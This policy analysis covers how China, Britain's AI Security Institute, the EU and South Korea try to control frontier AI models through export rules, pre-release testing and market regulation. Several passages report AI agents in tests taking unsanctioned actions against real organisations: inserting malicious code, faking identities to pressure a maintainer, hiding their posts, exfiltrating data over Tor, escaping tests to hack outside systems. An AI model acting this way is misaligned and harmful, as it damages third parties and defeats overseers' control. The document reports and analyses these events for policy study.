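In June, an American order led Anthropic to shut down Fable worldwide within hours. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, and once they were public, Beijing could not shut the model down worldwide. It could order Moonshot to close its online service and Chinese websites to delete their copies, but people abroad would keep theirs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control at publication and that export controls help only at the right chokepoints. Hardware requirements offer some protection, since running the most capable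 models at full capacity can take equipment worth millions of dollars, according to Webster. That would deter an amateur, but not a foreign intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group.

A government whose developers release open-weight models must decide whether to allow a release before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) expects that Beijing would handle a very dangerous model through the existing filing system. Developers would first test it with government agencies and trusted institutions, then offer monitored online access with real-name registration, and perhaps later release a weaker version to consumers. Releasing the weights would be the hardest decision, because open models are China's most successful way of spreading its AI around the world.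 The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* sees signs of a similar compromise, with rules that depend on a model's risk.

### Strong control, used for other things

Optimists about Chinese regulation can point to real powers. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop companies from releasing model weights, by legal or other means. The filing system already makes developers wait for officials before a public launch, and the data rules affect training. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the October proposal as Beijing making clear that it can stop models from flowing abroad, though it isn't doing so now.

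Sceptics can point out that officials have used these powers to censor political content, protect children and keep Manus out of American hands, and have relaxed rules that threatened growth. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. Open weights bring Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill, and help those with too few chips to serve all their customers, so restricting their release would hurt these companies.

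The sceptics describe the present more accurately, but the optimists' case depends on what Beijing would do with a more dangerous model. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests will eventually lead it to favour control. Altman could complain about Washington's request over GPT-5.6, but a Chinese executive would probably keep quiet about a similar request from Beijing, so outsiders may underestimate how much the government already does.

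Beijing can demand a filing, block a sale or hold back a release because the developers are in China. Its AI Plus plan, which sets targets for AI adoption, doesn't change those powers. A middle power could copy the targets exactly and still have no domestic developer like Moonshot to regulate.

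## Testing foreign models before release

Britain has no frontier developer to regulate, but AISI has often tested American models before release, at the developers' invitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation could change this. AISI is therefore the best case for studying whether expertise alone can give a country influence over safety.

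### What a tester needs from the developer

Early access matters most, because a test can affect a release only if the developer gets the results in time to act on them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had a pre-release version of the model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17, so it had about four days to respond to anything AISI found on the last day.

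Testers also need a version of the model without the usual safeguards. If a model refuses to hack, they learn little about the damage it could do if someone got past the refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, which covers a test that went wrong in July 2026, explains that the institute can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a "trusted testing partner".

The tests take a lot of time and compute. In April, AISI let a model use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at a simulated attack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. GPT-6 Astra later needed a median of 42.6 hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, nearly half of a four-day window. AISI can run many attempts at once, but if its staff find a wrong setting on the third day, they may not have time to start again.

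Testers also depend on the developer's staff to explain what access they have. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some security researchers don't understand what type of access developers have given them or how far they can probe a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI expects outside evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

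### What AISI offers in return

AISI offers developers skilled testers and simulated networks that they don't have to build themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. AISI also gives developers an outside check on their judgment. For example, it agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

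Developers are probably willing to work with AISI partly because it cannot block a release. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the European AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. If AISI could block releases, it would have more influence over them, but developers might show it less unless the law also required access.

All this is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. The £360 million that ministers listed or announced for AISI in 2026 would cover about two days of OpenAI's third-quarter costs. Even so, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has recruited its hundred or more technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

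Running a test costs little. At the median price, AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network would have cost about $2,000 in total. But that network took five months to design, build and secure, and the first models AISI tested solved it. A country that wants to copy AISI therefore has to keep paying people to build new tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The AI Security Institute gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

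Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation. To see whether the model could combine its skills, AISI used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to work its way through. This range, The Last Ones, represents a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

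Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May, a newer version had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Neither range had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

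Anthropic restricted the model, which it considered too powerful for general release. But it announced the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, together with the model, and AISI mentions no change in response to the tests in its account. AISI may have shared some findings privately before the announcement. Anthropic also knew about the model's hacking abilities from its own work, so it could easily have reached the same decision alone.

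### Nineteen unsanctioned actions, July 2026

In late July, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. However, one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

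That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

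AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain what happened.

AISI lists changes only to its own work. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, monitor runs as they happen and check that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI is investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its report mentions no new safeguard at either company. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but attributed this to a separate incident in one of its own hacking tests.

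The incident may still have improved later testing. AISI's exercises with GPT-6 Astra looked for much the same behaviour and measured how often the model attacked outside parties. OpenAI therefore had a rate for dangerous behaviour that researchers had previously seen only a few times, and it still released the model.

### The hardest network, December 2026

On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted weakness, so a model has to find its own way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin gives the times and costs.

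| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

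Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the test required.

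OpenAI told the Guardian that, after AISI's test, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. This is the closest any test described here comes to a documented effect on a release. But as Thesis9 relays the statement, OpenAI said only that these measures followed the test, not that the test led to them. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September and offered looser limits only through its Daybreak programme, so it would almost certainly have put strict safeguards on a stronger successor without the test. Four days is little time to retrain a model but may be enough to adjust filters and vetting rules, so AISI could have affected how strict those were.

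### Fixing jailbreaks

Capability tests like Zero Energy are also not very useful for improving safeguards. AISI had switched the safeguards off, so its result gave OpenAI no specific flaw to fix. Testers who look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, give the developer something much easier to act on.

OpenAI describes "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked. OpenAI doesn't separate its own staff's work from that of outsiders, so we can't tell how much AISI contributed. But AISI did test Astra before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which suggests that it regularly finds flaws for developers to fix.

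AISI has probably had its greatest influence through pre-release testing. If it finds a jailbreak that a developer's own staff would have missed, and the developer fixes it, AISI has changed a safeguard even if the model launches on schedule. But the effect is modest, because a developer can make many such fixes without giving up any control over whether to release the model.

### The dispute over access

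Even this influence requires access to the models, and in 2026 that access depended more visibly on the US government. The June directive against Anthropic made no exception for AISI's staff and ended the company's offer of Mythos to the EU. By late July, AISI was testing Mythos 5 again.

The US government then took more control over who else could see new models. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations in their early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

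On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version for cybersecurity and life sciences with relaxed safeguards. For the first time, it did not let AISI test a model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access and that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies.

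Anthropic didn't tell reporters why it hadn't submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but its launch announcement hinted at a reason. Only US organisations had the model, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was therefore still sharing its best model with Britain in the week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

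On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first. A senior official told Politico that the US did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Stan adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22.

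The White House's stated request was only that US agencies test models first. But if a developer releases a model as soon as those agencies finish, AISI can test it only after its public release. The official's claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had already finished testing that model.

On October 11, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course and American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, and reported that it also covered Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's *UK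 to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that AISI regained early access to OpenAI's models. Its access to Anthropic's models is less clear. Mythos 5.1 launched forty days before the reported reversal, and it is not publicly known whether AISI ever received the model. AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy.

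### Testers in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say that Britain often helped set them up. It is more useful to compare these bodies by their access and powers, because their names and mandates reveal little about what they can examine.

CAISI has the strongest position. Google, Microsoft and xAI were among the developers that joined its voluntary testing in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can't stop a release itself, but its parent department imposed the June export controls. A developer that ignores a worrying result from CAISI might therefore face action from the rest of the department, whereas ignoring AISI mainly risks embarrassment and a worse relationship with the British government.

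Unlike AISI, the European AI Office has a legal right under the AI Act to demand information about a general-purpose model and to evaluate it, including by appointing independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American arrangement, in which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first.

Singapore uses AI very widely, but in May it still had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos, a month after Britain's AISI had tested the model. Wide adoption evidently doesn't get a government into pre-release testing. Britain more likely got better access because of AISI's technical reputation and the country's security ties with the United States, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

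### Did expertise earn the access?

AISI's supporters can argue that its expertise earned it influence that no law provided. Developers have let it test unreleased models for years and trusted it with versions without safeguards. The incident in July gave them a good reason to stop, but OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra within weeks. When the White House intervened, Britain regained access in less than three weeks, which would have been harder for a government with nothing to offer.

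A more pessimistic interpretation is that AISI had access only while the US government allowed it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 even though no export control then applied to its models and the White House described its policy as a request. After the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to expect that refusing might lead to an order. AISI's expertise had not declined, so a loss of expertise can't explain why it lost access.

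The two interpretations differ most over why the White House reversed its request. If American officials decided that AISI's tests helped protect American systems too, AISI kept its access because of its expertise. If they reversed the request as a diplomatic favour to Narayan, they could withdraw that favour after the next disagreement. Butcher reports that the two governments remain divided over how tightly to regulate AI. The published accounts mention lobbying but not the arguments that worked.

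The pessimists have the better case on access. A developer may want AISI to test its models because of AISI's expertise, but it also needs its own government's permission. RUSI's argument about "securitisation", in which governments recast access to AI as a matter of national security, suggests that this permission could become harder to get. The three tests that brought AISI the most attention in 2026 were all about hacking, the area where Washington has the strongest reasons to keep a model to itself. As AISI gets better at revealing these abilities, American officials may see its access as more sensitive.

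The September dispute is also a rough test of AISI's influence over releases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and then Opus 5.5 without submitting either to AISI first. It didn't wait or even object publicly, as it would have if it had considered AISI's approval necessary. This suggests that AISI's tests are useful to Anthropic but are not a condition of release. The launches don't show that AISI's absence was harmless, because AISI could have found flaws that Anthropic would have fixed.

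Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, make Inspect an industry standard and research ways to verify claims about AI systems. This would keep AISI useful if the US shut it out again, and a widely used test can shape how developers evaluate their own models. But this influence would be slower and less direct than telling OpenAI about a flaw the week before a launch.

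### Signs that access is shrinking

A safety institute can lose much of its access while its agreements with developers remain in place. The following signs would show the loss before an official announcement.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Recent evidence from AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing windows | Testers can't repeat failed runs or study surprising results | Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra |
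| Tests only after release | The developer has already made its decision | Mythos 5.1 launched without a prior test |
| Safeguards stay on | Testers can't measure what the model could do | AISI still received GPT-6.2 Astra with cyber safeguards off |
| Fewer developers take part | The institute can't compare models or spot a lagging company | December results cover only OpenAI |
| Access needs US approval | The host government can end the arrangement quietly | Reported for companies' early-access partners in August; AISI cut off in September |

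Four days is a short time to test a model that can spend 15 hours on a single attack, but outsiders can't tell whether testing time has shrunk without the dates for earlier models. AISI could show any change by publishing when it received access to each model, which safeguards the developer had removed, how long AISI had to test before launch, and what the developer fixed as a result. Developers might object to some of these disclosures, and AISI has no power to overrule them.

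## Regulating foreign models through the domestic market

AISI can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees. But a government that is willing to keep a product out of its own market can require any developer selling there, wherever it is based, to meet duties such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents, and can punish those that don't comply. The EU has built its policy on frontier models around this idea, and South Korea has a weaker version.

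### What a developer can do about a foreign rule

A developer facing such a rule can follow it everywhere, follow it only in the market concerned, withhold the product, or ask its own government to get the rule removed.

If the developer follows the rule everywhere, the government gains influence far beyond its borders. People often call this the Brussels effect, because the EU has done it most. The effect is likely when the market is too valuable to give up and the rule affects something the developer does only once, such as training. A frontier model costs too much for anyone to train a second one for Europe. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, worked in a similar way. Schwab and colleagues describe how companies rebuilt their personal data systems to meet EU standards, after which running a weaker parallel system elsewhere made no economic sense.

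Some things are easy to vary by country, such as a document, a content filter or an age check. A developer then has little reason to follow the rule anywhere else. Online services routinely estimate where a user is from the internet connection. (Anthropic's difficulty in June was that the US order depended on nationality, which is much harder to check.)

It makes sense for a foreign developer to withhold its product if the market is small, or if the rule is unclear or expensive to follow. In 2024, Meta kept its Llama models that could interpret images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU avoided whatever risks those models posed to its own users, but it didn't change how Meta built them.

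A developer will ask its host government for help against a foreign rule if the rule is burdensome enough to justify asking and the host already dislikes foreign regulation. The developer can then get its way, whatever the merits of its argument, if the host threatens tariffs, limits on access to chips, or something else that matters more to the regulating country than the rule.

Widespread adoption of AI both strengthens and weakens a government's leverage over foreign developers. A developer has more to lose by leaving a country that uses a lot of AI. But if the country's hospitals and companies rely on one American model, its government will find it painful to ban that model, and the developer will know this.

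### The EU's rules

The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold.

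The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It must protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The EU's compulsory evaluation goes further than California's SB 53, which mainly makes developers publish and follow their own plans.

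The Act does not specify what makes an evaluation good. A Code of Practice, published in 2025, provides much of the detail, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

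Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it complies, but Schwab and colleagues note that this doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European standard could do that, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards and, as a last resort, make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Based on OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, its maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion, equal to a little over five days of its adjusted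 costs. Losing access to a market of about 450 million people would harm the company considerably more than the fine.

### The AI Office's first four months

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Masha Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation, copyright and how companies monitor models in use. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls them a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation.

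By then the Office had several incidents to ask about. OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

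The Commission then sharpened its language. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents. On October 9, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

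Five days later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

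The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI decided for itself how much loss of monitorability to accept in GPT-6 Astra. The Commission can demand safeguards but has not set its own limit.

So far the AI Office has obtained information, which a government without such a law could only request. There is no public sign that it has fined a developer, restricted a model or ordered a change to one. Its questions may have prompted developers to tighten their security, but the developers had good reason to do that anyway after their agents hacked other companies.

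One episode suggests that the reporting duty doesn't work reliably. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required. The duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. A similar omission now would be much stronger evidence that developers don't take the Act seriously.

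The AI Office may be limited more by staff than by legal powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a broader count of 40 people working on AI safety. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff but no legal powers. The Office can partly make up for its staff shortage with outside experts, and a regulation in force since August 10 sets out how it selects them and how developers must give access to a model (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). It has also hired METR, an American evaluation organisation, to help with methods for assessing loss of control.

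Campaigners want the EU to use its enforcement powers. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, notes that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results, and to move from asking questions to evaluating models, fining developers and removing models from the market if necessary.

### Does the law reach a model in testing?

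The summer's incidents happened during tests, before any customer could use the models involved. That exposes a weakness in regulating through the market, because a developer can do a great deal with a model before selling it.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic-risk models apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Constantin reports that some lawyers disagree because they think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. A model that hacks a company during a test may not have been put on the market yet.

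The wording of the powers supports Gori's doubts. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this doesn't affect a model the developer is still testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to a different one. Pandit would prefer that regulators specify safeguards, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

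The Commission has much more leverage over a model that a developer later sells in the EU than over one that never goes on sale there. If the model is sold there, the Office can ask how the developer assessed and contained it from the beginning, and a poor answer could put the sale at risk. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so on the narrow reading of the law the Office would have had no power over the model even if OpenAI's staff had kept using it internally.

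### South Korea's narrower law

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in their sample that have written binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI. The Act applies to foreign companies that serve the Korean market, and the largest of them must appoint a local representative.

Its safety duties cover few models. A decree under the Act limits them to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology of their time, and are likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. In the summer, the government was still consulting on more detailed rules for these systems.

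| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others | At least 10^26 operations, plus the two further conditions |
| Main safety duties | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; secure it; report serious incidents | Assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to safety incidents; submit the results to the science ministry |
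| Strongest order | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Stop or correct a violation |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $22,000) |

A team in South Korea's national model competition has enough chips for at most about 3 × 10^25 operations in six months, so it could train a model that exceeds the EU's compute threshold but not South Korea's.

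South Korea's fine of $22,000 is tiny by comparison. OpenAI spends that much in less than ten seconds, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's influence on a foreign developer therefore depends on whether the company wants to stay on good terms with the ministry or fears an order to stop a violation.

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Korean law requires developers to evaluate their models. Their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty to do so, but a later section says that Article 30 of the Korean Act imposes one. The abstract is closer to the Korean text. Article 30 is mainly about government support for voluntary verification and certification. It says that companies should make an effort to have "high-impact" AI verified in advance, and whether AI is "high-impact" depends on how people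 use it, for instance in medicine or hiring, rather than on how capable the underlying model is.

The binding duty in South Korea's Act is in Article 32, which requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the very large systems that the decree covers. A developer could hardly do this well without testing the model, so the duty may lead to some evaluation in practice. But the Act does not clearly require evaluation or specify any particular test, whereas the EU's Act explicitly requires evaluation and adversarial testing. South Korea's Act also doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control as risks that a developer must assess.

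### How much of this exists elsewhere

Other middle powers have mostly issued advice. To compare them, Schwab and colleagues collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and the EU between June 8 and July 30, 2026. They worked from official texts, asked outside experts to check each jurisdiction, and recorded where they looked for a rule and found none. They collected 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions in the four areas they studied.

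Only 85 of those provisions, or 22%, were in binding law, and the EU had 26 of them. Ten jurisdictions had no binding AI law of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are subject to the EU's. Elsewhere, the binding rules rarely apply to the company that trained the model. Brazil's, for example, cover courts that use AI and people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six were binding. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most named a kind of test but did not define a failing result. A developer could therefore comply with many of these provisions and still release a model that testing had shown to be dangerous.

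A country can have an institute, a strategy and safety guidance without being able to compel a developer such as OpenAI to act. Eleven jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but only the European AI Office has enforcement powers. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

These counts have limits. Schwab and colleagues took their definitions partly from EU law, so the EU was bound to score well. They also excluded defence and national security, and they studied the text of documents, not how companies behave. This last limit matters most in Japan, which has no binding AI law. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency issued only a recommendation. But a label on a shopping assistant is far easier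 to obtain than a change to a frontier model, and nobody has shown that guidance can bring about such a change.

### When governments blocked a product

Governments can also use laws that have nothing to do with frontier AI. In early 2026, several used such laws against Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Users had discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images.

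X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. On January 12, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X. On January 14, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so at the start of February.

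Governments very probably changed this decision. X had tried a weaker restriction only days before, and Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks after the company made commitments. It is less clear which government was responsible, because California's attorney general also opened an investigation on January 14 and X faced widespread public anger. Indonesia and Malaysia might have achieved much less if they had acted alone.

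X's announcement combined two of the possible responses. The limit on editing photographs applied to everyone, while the second measure depended on local law. Both measures restricted what the product would do for users, without requiring xAI to retrain Grok or test its next model differently.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how its app handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority found the answer wholly inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then, the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

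South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on February 15, 2025, while the regulator examined the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. Downloads resumed on April 28.

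That opt-out is the closest either case came to affecting training, and it only kept some users' words out of future training data. It didn't change which capabilities DeepSeek developed or how the company tested them. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so Italians and South Koreans could still download the model and run it on their own computers.

These cases suggest that a block works best against a visible harm with a simple fix. Officials could check for themselves whether Grok still produced the images, but it would be harder to check whether a model had become less able to design a pathogen. A country that blocked a model over such a risk would need technical evidence that few governments can produce. The EU responded to the Grok case by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

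### Can Europe still regulate American developers?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that Europe is too late to regulate foreign models through its domestic market, because rules of this kind work best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials negotiate the details quietly and companies build departments to comply. By the time anyone objects, undoing the system is more trouble than living with it. The GDPR benefited from this, but each new attempt attracts opposition sooner, and AI is now among the most prominent issues in world politics.

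Leicht therefore expects enforcement to fail when it would matter. If a rule becomes annoying enough, a developer will ask the US government for help, and European governments that fear retaliation will back down. That leaves transparency rules, and Leicht doubts that the EU's version adds enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort. The attempt may even do harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import.

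Leicht concedes that the Act's rules for general-purpose models are its least flawed part and that the Code's safety chapter implements them well. Leicht also accepts that a condition on market entry in effect regulates development if a company has to change how it develops a model to meet the condition. The disagreement is about whether Europe would dare to enforce such a condition.

Events since August partly support both sides. The EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Politics has also become less hostile to restrictions. The US government has held back frontier models, and Soares reports that Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow frontier development. A developer that has called for a slowdown would look inconsistent if it complained to Washington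 because European regulators asked about containment.

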